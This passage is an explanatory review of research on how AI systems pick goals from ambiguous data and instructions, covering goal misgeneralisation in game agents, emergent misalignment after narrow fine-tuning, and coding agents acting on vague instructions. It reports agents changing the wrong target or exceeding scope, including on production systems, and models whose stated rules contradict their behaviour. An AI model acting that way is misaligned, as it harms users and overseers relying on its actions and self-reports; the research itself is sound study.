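Those failures might have been due to wording. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) ran a stricter test in which the demonstrations provably determined the rule. Each item has seven or eight attributes, each of which is low, medium or high. A rule sets conditions on a few of them, for example "the first attribute is at least medium and the fifth is at most medium". Some rules require every condition to hold, others any one condition, and others a minimum number of them. The models were told which of these three types applied.

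For each of 48 rules, the researchers gave the models 100 or 200 labelled items and checked every other possible rule against them by computer. With 100 items, only one rule fit in 47 cases, and two fit in the remaining case. With 200 items, only one rule fit in every case. An ideal learner would have made almost no mistakes. The median number of items needed to single out one rule was between 14 and 52, depending on the type of rule.

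Four open-weight models predicted the labels of new items with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule, then applied each stated rule mechanically to the same items. The stated rules gave the right label only 50% to 63% of the time, and almost none were fully correct.

| Type of rule | Accuracy of direct predictions | Accuracy of the stated rule | Fully correct rules |
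|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions must hold | 72–83% | 52–63% | 0–6% |
| Any one condition is enough | 69–80% | 50–51% | 0% |
| A minimum number must hold | 67–73% | 51–53% | 0% |

The models' most common mistake was to include too many attributes. They listed about seven on average, when at most four mattered. When the researchers supplied the correct rule in plain English, the models' own predictions were 76% to 100% accurate, so difficulty with applying rules doesn't explain the gap. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check and revise their answers didn't reliably improve the rules they stated.

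A model can predict fairly well without using a rule, for example by comparing a new item with similar examples. It may also use a rule it can't state. In either case, a user can't rely on the model's description to predict what it will do. For a given model, the stated rule contradicted 32% to 39% of the correct predictions.

Hints helped, but less than the headline figures suggest. When Liu and colleagues named the relevant attributes and their permitted levels, the models stated the correct rule 81% to 100% of the time for the first two types, but for those types the hints gave away the whole answer. The researchers then added to each attribute one wrong level that the labelled items contradicted, and success on the "any one condition" rules fell to between 0% and 38%. The models seem to have copied the hint without checking it against the examples.

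These four models date from 2024 and early 2025. The frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable, so their accuracy could be very different. The older GPT-3 results are an even poorer guide to current performance.

Training can narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 rules of the "minimum number" type. Before training, it never recovered a complete rule from the demonstrations. After training on both stating rules and predicting labels, it recovered 97% of new rules and predicted labels with 98% accuracy. It also improved on the other two types of rule, which it hadn't been trained on.

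A model trained only on stating rules could write down the correct rule and still fail to apply it in its direct predictions. Its recovery rate was almost the same, at 96%, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing.

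## Which goal does training select when the data fit several?

Training, unlike examples in a prompt, changes a model's weights and so affects how the model handles every later input. If the training data fit both the animal rule and the outdoor rule, the trained model will still assign some letter to "The duck is in the museum".

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The pipeline includes the data, the type of model and the training procedure.

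D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious, so early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 days. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, compared with about 4.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error, the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*.

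### Same training, different seeds

Neural networks have far more parameters, so nobody can list all the solutions that fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues instead train the same network many times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They check that the copies score similarly on held-out data, then run *stress tests* on inputs that the training source rarely or never produces.

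In one case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ordinary photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger model with much more training data was more accurate, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast photos, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

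Retraining a model with different random seeds helps distinguish two reasons it might fail. Sometimes the wrong feature improves predictions on the training data, as when a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Models that differ only in their seed should all share a defect like that. If they fail in different ways instead, the training data probably didn't determine which features to use.

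Language models can vary much more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On held-out examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

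McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies used grammar or just looked for shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

The copies agreed on other mistakes. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", but no copy got more than 4% of such pairs right. Their handling of swapped subjects and objects seems to have varied by chance, while a shared bias led them all to get passives wrong. Comparing the copies would reveal only the first problem, so their agreement doesn't mean they learned the intended rule.

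Some differences between copies are due to luck on a particular test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) looks at 1,000 training runs of a small version of BERT. Their error rates on one test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated figure for the whole data source was 0.21. For a larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation did not come from the choice of test set. Test-set luck can't plausibly account for a range of 0% to 66%.

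Keeping the run with the best held-out score doesn't solve the problem. Among runs of the small BERT, the top 15% on one held-out set scored only 0.09 points above average on a second held-out set, even though both sets came from the same source.

### The coin at the end of the level

Seed experiments show that training selects arbitrarily among rules, but the rival rules are usually unknown. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) set up the rival rules deliberately. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. Their agent learned by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. It saw no demonstrations, but the levels and rewards provided similar evidence about the goal.

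Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The reward was correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" both earned it. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

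"Go to the end" was ambiguous because the training levels ended at a wall, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall or simply to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

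In a maze game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. No training level had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

### Why a few separating levels may not be enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end. They trained on 100,000 levels, so about 2,000 had a randomly placed coin. If every random placement separated the goals, the survival formula gives an ideal learner a 95% chance of seeing a separating level within 149 levels. The result fits the statistical theory, but this is a very easy test of the theory.

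*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller shares in three maze games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse has to open chests with keys, and an easy mistake is to collect more keys than it needs.

| Training levels | Share that separates the goals | What an ideal learner could do | What the trained agent did |
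|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | 0% | Only guess | Ran to the end |
| CoinRun, some random coins | About 2% | Find the intended goal | Missed the coin much less often |
| Cheese usually on a dish | 1% | Find the intended goal | Went to the cheese |
| Cheese usually in the corner | 1% | Find the intended goal | Often went to the corner |
| Keys and chests | 1% | Find the intended goal | Collected too many keys |

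With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key games learned the intended goal only when separating levels made up about 10% of the total. At a share of 1%, an ideal learner would need 299 levels. The agents trained on fresh levels throughout, almost certainly far more than 299, so they had the evidence at that share but didn't learn the intended goal from it.

A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests why. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy whose average is within ε of the best possible. If separating levels make up a share *p* of training, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most *p* on average, so training can settle on the wrong goal whenever

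$$p\le\varepsilon.$$

For an ideal learner, the evidence grows with *pn*, the expected number of separating cases. But if training stops within ε of the best average, the number of levels *n* doesn't matter. With ε = 0.02 and *p* = 1%, going to the corner is good enough even after a billion levels. More training could reduce ε, but in the dish game, much longer training made the agent only slightly more reliable.

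The theorem shows that training can select the wrong goal, not that it will. It also doesn't explain why one game needs a share of 1% and another 10%, since that depends on ε and on which goal is easier for the network to learn. But raising the share helps. With a method that replays the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best score, the corner agent learned the intended goal at a share of 1%.

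Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar failure when an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. It had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so the training data distinguished the two goals, but an agent that pursued shields still did well in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced enough steps without monsters to learn the difference.

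### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

These game-playing agents started with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model has already learned about law, medicine and crime before it is trained on an ambiguous data set. Since 2025, most work on how such models generalise from narrow data has concerned *emergent misalignment*. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it when they *fine-tuned* (further trained) a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored".

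Researchers have since produced the effect with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three models, each fine-tuned on misaligned answers in one domain. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts from outside that domain and collected eight answers per prompt.

| Domain of the fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers outside the domain |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% |
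| Finance | 34.5% |
| Sports | 27.3% |

The finance data fit at least two rules: "give harmful advice about finance and behave normally otherwise" and "give harmful advice about everything". If every training prompt is about finance, their disagreement rate is zero, so the statistical theory can't predict which rule the model will learn.

The results don't match either rule exactly. Outside finance, a model that followed the narrow rule would almost never give misaligned answers, and one that followed the broad rule would almost always give them. The finance model gave them about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues also find large differences between questions, with average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99. "Selecting a goal" therefore only approximately describes what happens to these models.

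The rates depend on how researchers measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which changing the judge or scoring threshold substantially changed the rate for the same answers. Researchers using such scores can also mistake a general loss of ability for misalignment. The paper's benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with the original and a control trained on harmless data, and tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour separately.

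### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

Training on financial data could change only a model's answers about finance, or it could change its answers on other topics too. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution is easier to reach than the narrow one, according to measures of efficiency and stability. It also consistently has a lower loss on the narrow training data, as *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* notes in summarising their work. This is surprising, because the narrow change would seem easier. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites a survey, taken before the first results came out, in which experts found the broad effect highly unexpected.

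The lower loss means that the two solutions are not exactly tied in training, even though the two rules fit the demonstrations equally well. Fine-tuning rewards a model for giving high probability to the exact words of each answer, so it can favour a solution that predicts the wording slightly better, a difference that a description of the two rules leaves out.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reports that a very small change to the weights can produce the effect. The researchers used a *rank-1 adapter*, which leaves a layer's original weights *W* alone and adds one adjustable term to its output:

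$$W\mathbf{x}\;\longrightarrow\;W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

Here **x** is the layer's input, and training adjusts the vectors **u** and **v**. The adapter shifts the output along a single line set by **u**, by an amount that depends on **v** and the input. A suitable **u** can make the model harmful in general if **v** produces a shift for most prompts, but making it harmful only about finance requires a **v** that produces a large shift for finance prompts and almost none for others. Having to be selective in this way may explain why the narrow solution is harder to reach.

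Zhang and colleagues looked for a training schedule that would avoid the broad solution. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They tried 29 schedules, according to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and none produced a model that fitted the training data at least as well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. The small differences between runs were probably noise, since they shrank as the researchers collected more answers. But the experiment used only one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have reached much the same solution.

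### Adding examples or changing the instruction

Adding good answers from other domains should distinguish the narrow rule from the broad one, because the broad rule would produce bad answers there. If the training examples are reliable, a single good medical answer rules out "give harmful advice about everything".

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers found that differences in response length explained most of why a few well-behaved examples had at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. Length had varied along with good and bad behaviour. After they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, repeated rounds of training could make the models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. A few added examples can therefore separate the two rules a researcher has in mind and still leave the model with an easier rule that nobody considered.

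The instructions in the training prompts can matter as much as the answers. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a request for the bad behaviour, such as insecure code, to the training prompts. The data then fit a third rule, "write insecure code when asked to", which requires no misbehaviour on ordinary prompts. The broad rule also fits every example, so the disagreement rate on the training data is still zero. Yet models trained this way tend to misbehave less when nobody asks them to. The statistical theory can explain this only by assuming that models start out more inclined to follow instructions than to be harmful in general.

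### Simplicity, prior knowledge or optimisation?

When several goals fit the training data equally well, researchers usually explain which one the model learns by the goal's simplicity, what the model already knew, or the path that training took.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it uses simpler features or provides more frequent rewards. "Go right" does seem simpler than "find the coin", and keys are easier to get than opened chests. The agents also made the same choices across several seeds, which suggests a bias rather than luck. But it's hard to say in advance why yellow should be simpler than a line, and if simplicity is measured only after seeing which goal the agents learned, no result could contradict the explanation.

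Simplicity also depends on what a network can already represent. "Harmful advice about everything" may be a small change for a language model because it learned a general concept of harmful advice in pretraining. A network without that concept would have to learn each harmful answer separately. So for a pretrained model, explanations based on simplicity and on prior knowledge partly overlap.

The most direct evidence that prior knowledge affects the outcome comes from predicting a model's behaviour before fine-tuning it. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning and used it to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The scores of fine-tuned models also correlated with those of the pretrained model, which had not had safety training, but only at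 about 0.3. Prior knowledge can't be the only factor, because the pattern of bad answers also varies with the narrow dataset used for fine-tuning.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) trained a model on artificial tasks in five domains, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers from one domain. Misalignment spread further on tasks that the model had already learned well. The paper suggests that the model uses shared computations across domains for these tasks, so a change in one domain affects the others. For tasks it has learned badly, the model may use separate computations in each domain.

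One popular version of the prior-knowledge explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model adopt a different *persona*. To test this, researchers compared a model's internal activity when it was told to be evil and when it was told to be kind. They found that narrow fine-tuning moves the model along the direction that separates the two. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

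Alternatively, the model may have just forgotten some of its safety training, without learning a harmful goal. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues) found that training a model to stop refusing requests in one narrow area can also cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment. But the most downvoted answers caused more, so the content of the answers also matters, and forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

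The evidence for optimisation is strongest in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, where all 100 copies had the same data and pretrained weights. They suggest that training can end at many different solutions without favouring any of them. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the copies using grammar and those relying on shared words lie in separate *basins*, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Once training has entered one basin, small steps are unlikely to take it to the other.

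Varying the random seeds can also help separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well at the task, but they differed in how closely their associations between gender and occupation matched the actual share of women in each occupation, with correlations ranging from about 0.3 to 0.7. The paper's statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounted for a little over a quarter of this variation, and the fine-tuning seed for most of the rest.

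## What do language models do with ambiguous instructions?

An instruction can rule out candidate goals before the learner sees any demonstrations. For example, "Put an X on every sentence that mentions an animal" excludes the outdoor rule, but "Put an X on the nature sentences" fits both the animal rule and the outdoor rule, so the learner still has to choose between them.

For a Bayesian learner, the words of an instruction multiply the odds between two goals:

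$$\frac{P(\text{animal}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{outdoor}\mid\text{words})}=\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{animal})}{P(\text{words}\mid\text{outdoor})}\times\frac{P(\text{animal})}{P(\text{outdoor})}.$$

In the earlier example, the outdoor rule started out 100 times as likely as the animal rule, and it took about 429 demonstrations at *p* = 1% to make the animal rule 95% likely. A single phrase has the same effect if people who want the animal rule are 1,900 times as likely to write it as people who want the outdoor rule.

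Because the disagreement rate doesn't appear in this formula, an instruction can easily separate two goals that almost never differ in behaviour, as long as people describe them differently. But an instruction like "delete the old branch" can fit two goals with completely different results.

### Missing information and double meanings

The "bat" in "Put an X on every sentence with a bat" can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so the learner has two complete goals to choose between. "Put an X on the right ones" leaves out the rule, so the set of possible goals is open-ended. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem semantic ambiguity and uses "underspecification" only for the second, a narrower meaning than usual.

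Ordinary questions often leave out a detail. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous questions into six main types, most of which involve something unstated, such as the year in "Who was the president?" or the version of a film. Only one type covers wording with several meanings. For example, someone who asks for "the flower of the dead in Spanish" may want a literal translation or the flower that symbolises the dead.

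### Ten programs that all agree

One programming exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, use this case to challenge a common method for detecting unclear instructions, which is to sample several programs and check whether they behave differently.

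Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 short Python exercises from MBPP. Each exercise had three altered versions: one ambiguous, one with a requirement missing and one with contradictory requirements. The researchers sampled ten programs from each model for each version and ran them on the same test inputs. All ten programs gave identical outputs on 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and version. With 25 programs, the range was still 23.8% to 61.6%.

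The programs often agreed on the wrong reading. On 23% to 55% of the altered exercises, all ten behaved identically and failed the tests, compared with 10% to 16% of the originals. Some of these failures were unavoidable, since no program can satisfy contradictory requirements and a missing requirement may be impossible to guess. But a user comparing the outputs would have seen no sign of a problem. The count of agreements may be slightly high, because a limited set of tests can miss differences that appear only on rare inputs.

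Disagreement among sampled programs is still a useful warning when it appears. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini generated a question for a simulated user whenever its programs disagreed. Its accuracy on the ambiguous exercises rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the 75.8% it had scored on the original versions. On 23% of the exercises, all its sampled programs shared the same mistake, so it returned a wrong program without generating a question. Its questions also covered only the differences among its own programs. For example, if two wrong programs differed in how they handled an empty list, the question would be about empty lists.

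### What repeated sampling measures

Ten matching programs sampled from a model show that it strongly favours one reading of the instruction, but other readings may fit just as well. Suppose two readings fit equally well. Ten samples will all match about 90% of the time if the model picks one reading 99% of the time, but less than 1% of the time if it picks that reading 60% of the time.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. After 299 matching samples, one can be 95% confident that the model produces any other reading less than 1% of the time. The same calculation gives the number of demonstrations needed to exclude a neighbour at *p* = 1%. But because the samples come from the model, half of its users could still want a reading that it almost never produces.

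The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. If two possible next words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the first probability to 88%. When Richter and Papadakis raised GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of original MBPP exercises on which it consistently gave the same wrong answer fell from 15.1% to 10.3%.

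If an instruction fits two readings equally well, the model's default reading is a clue to its prior. This is only an analogy with the sorting problem, where both rules predict a letter for every sentence, so anyone can calculate how much evidence a letter provides. But nobody knows how often people with different goals would write a particular request, or has a complete list of those goals. A default reading may also reflect a habit from training, such as writing the most common kind of program, rather than an estimate of what the user wants.

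### When agents act on vague instructions

A user can discard a bad program, but an agent with access to files and live systems can do damage before anyone checks its work. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions. They made one part of each task's instructions ambiguous or left it out: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. They tested five models in four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for 20,160 runs in total.

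| Instruction | Work completed | Constraints obeyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average, unclear goals reduced completion by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced compliance by 73 points but completion by only two. Noncompliance is easier to overlook because the user still receives finished work.

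The researchers checked every constraint from the original task, including those they had removed from the instruction. The 4.7% is therefore how often agents happened to follow rules they hadn't been given, so these figures don't measure disobedience. Agents that asked a question got no reply, so some runs were unfinished because the agent had sensibly stopped to ask.

Missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguous information did in all three categories, but Pu and colleagues found that vague wording can sometimes be worse. Phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail may make the gap easier to notice.

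In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on actions that hit the wrong target or go too far. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each job has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action and the target and in how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers ran five combinations of model and harness, with no human approving individual actions.

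When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or exceeded the intended scope 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, or in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The clarity of the target mattered most. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe and correct when the target was fully named, but only 8.6% were when the description was vaguest, such as "the old one". Even with the vaguest descriptions, the most cautious combination acted in 36.4% of runs and the least cautious in 81.3%.

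The potential damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could affect a shared or production system. The expected loss from a guess is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the damage, so a careful agent should guess less as the damage grows.

### How often do models ask?

Models can often recognise that a question is ambiguous but still not ask for clarification. Su and Cardie gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they requested clarification at most about 5% of the time. The 60% to 80% figures may overstate how well the models recognise ambiguity, because most of them also labelled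 many clear questions as ambiguous.

Agents built on newer models ask for clarification more often, but the rates in UnderSpecBench ranged from 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another, so the rate can't directly measure the model's uncertainty about the goal. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more as the intended action became vaguer or the possible damage increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which branch to delete, while a vague intention doesn't.

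A newer model may ask fewer clarifying questions than an older one. In a piece-placing task, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that GPT-5 asked by far the most questions, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too few to determine whether their questions were about the right piece. All three models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more uncertain.

Pu and colleagues measured how much asking users for clarification helps agents on long tasks. They removed goals, constraints, inputs or context from tasks in three existing benchmarks, creating 285 variants. They ran repeated trials to see whether agents always failed without the missing detail, sometimes succeeded, or reliably inferred it. The researchers then let the agents question a simulated user.

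On tasks that use external tools, the five models asked questions in 50% to 97% of runs. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the tasks when it could not ask, 78% when it could, and 100% when it had the full instructions. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and did not improve, but it had already solved 79% without asking.

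Agents do much worse when a task leaves out several details they can't reasonably guess. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 tasks, each missing three to five such details. With full information, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing details, they solved only 5% to 39%.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models on these tasks, resolved 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14%. Only a little over half of each model's questions concerned a real gap. An agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts.

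Many gaps became apparent only after work began. When Opus 4.6 could read the task but not inspect the database, it found only 11% of the gaps. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to know. Models can be trained, at least partly, to ask for what they need. After reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and solved more tasks.

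Everyday use also provides some evidence. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This finding doesn't show whether it asks the right questions, and complex tasks aren't necessarily ambiguous.

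### When is a question worth asking?

A model that asked about every ambiguity would be exhausting to use. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, delays the work and can erode trust. Frequent requests for approval may also become a formality. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which could mean that most actions are fine or that people have stopped reading the prompts.

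OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". A simple calculation shows when that is. Let *q* be the probability that the default reading is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)L>c.$$

When the intended goal and a near neighbour rarely disagree, asking which is right may not be worthwhile, even if the learner has no idea. Suppose the animal and outdoor rules are equally likely and the learner has 1,000 sentences to sort. Guessing causes an average of 10 wrong letters if the rules disagree on 2% of the sentences, and 250 if they disagree on half. If asking a question is as bad as getting 50 letters wrong, it is worthwhile only in the second case.

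Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models make this trade-off in a game where two speakers give instructions for building with coloured blocks. An instruction might ask for three blue blocks and then "two blocks" to their left, which suggests that the second stack should also be blue. One speaker, Pia, leaves out a detail only when the obvious inference is correct. For the other, Lisa, that inference is correct in only four of twelve cases.

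A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. A model that asks and then gets the structure right earns 5 points, so it should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. Once it knows the speakers, it should never question Pia, but it should question Lisa whenever she leaves something out, because guessing with her loses 3.3 points on average.

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures, both speakers |
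|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy once the speakers are known | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models adapted its questions to the speaker. GPT-5.1 almost always guessed, and the other two asked Pia nearly as often as Lisa. Yet in a separate experiment without questions, GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence the most when Lisa's instructions were incomplete. Human participants could type questions but received no answers. Half of them asked at least one question, and this group asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's.

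The game also shows why the evidence an instruction provides depends on who wrote it. When Pia writes "two blocks", the colour can be inferred, but when Lisa writes it, it gives little evidence about the colour. This is the same problem as the unknown planner, except that the behaviour to interpret is words.

Models adjust how often they ask questions when told how much a question would burden the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, and it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124. It also asked more when the missing detail was essential. It averaged about one question per run when the detail was essential and the user was waiting, compared with 0.22 when it could infer the detail and the user was busy.

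Agents can sometimes find missing requirements without asking or guessing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. But 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project itself. Asking also won't reveal a requirement the user doesn't know about. For example, someone who wants an online shop to retry failed payments may not realise that the shop's records show the bank often charging customers even when the payment appears to have failed.

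Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the instruction covered at most two of five requirements and the agent could discover the rest from the project. Eight frontier models succeeded on 61% to 83% of the tasks with full instructions, but their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points with partial ones. On their first attempt, models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when they treated the instruction as evidence than when they were told to treat it as complete. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers examined, the agent's own check had displayed the problem, but the agent never fixed it.

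## Which demonstrations and questions separate near neighbours fastest?

Most of the counts so far assume nobody chooses the inputs. Of the 299 random sentences the learner needed at *p* = 1%, only about three separate the animal rule from the outdoor rule. A demonstrator who suspects the learner is considering the outdoor rule can instead show "The duck is in the museum" with an X.

Choosing the inputs also helps when the demonstrator makes mistakes. If each letter is right 90% of the time, one separating sentence leaves a 10% chance of picking the wrong rule. Taking the majority of three separating sentences lowers that to 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). With random sentences, it took about 380 to get the error below 5%.

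The learner can also choose the inputs. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of learning a cut-off, such as "X if the sentence has at most *k* words, otherwise Y". With *n* random examples, the error shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. A learner that picks its own inputs can halve the range of possible cut-offs each time, so it needs at most ten questions to find one among 1,000. A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 40 needs only two examples, a 40-word sentence with an X and a 41-word sentence with a Y.

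### Teaching sets

A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other candidate. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a set of candidates *C* as the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever candidate is hardest to teach:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\;\min_{T\text{ teaches }c}|T|.$$

The examples must identify the intended rule for any learner that chooses only rules consistent with them. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree on a code in which, say, a sentence about a duck means "rule 7".

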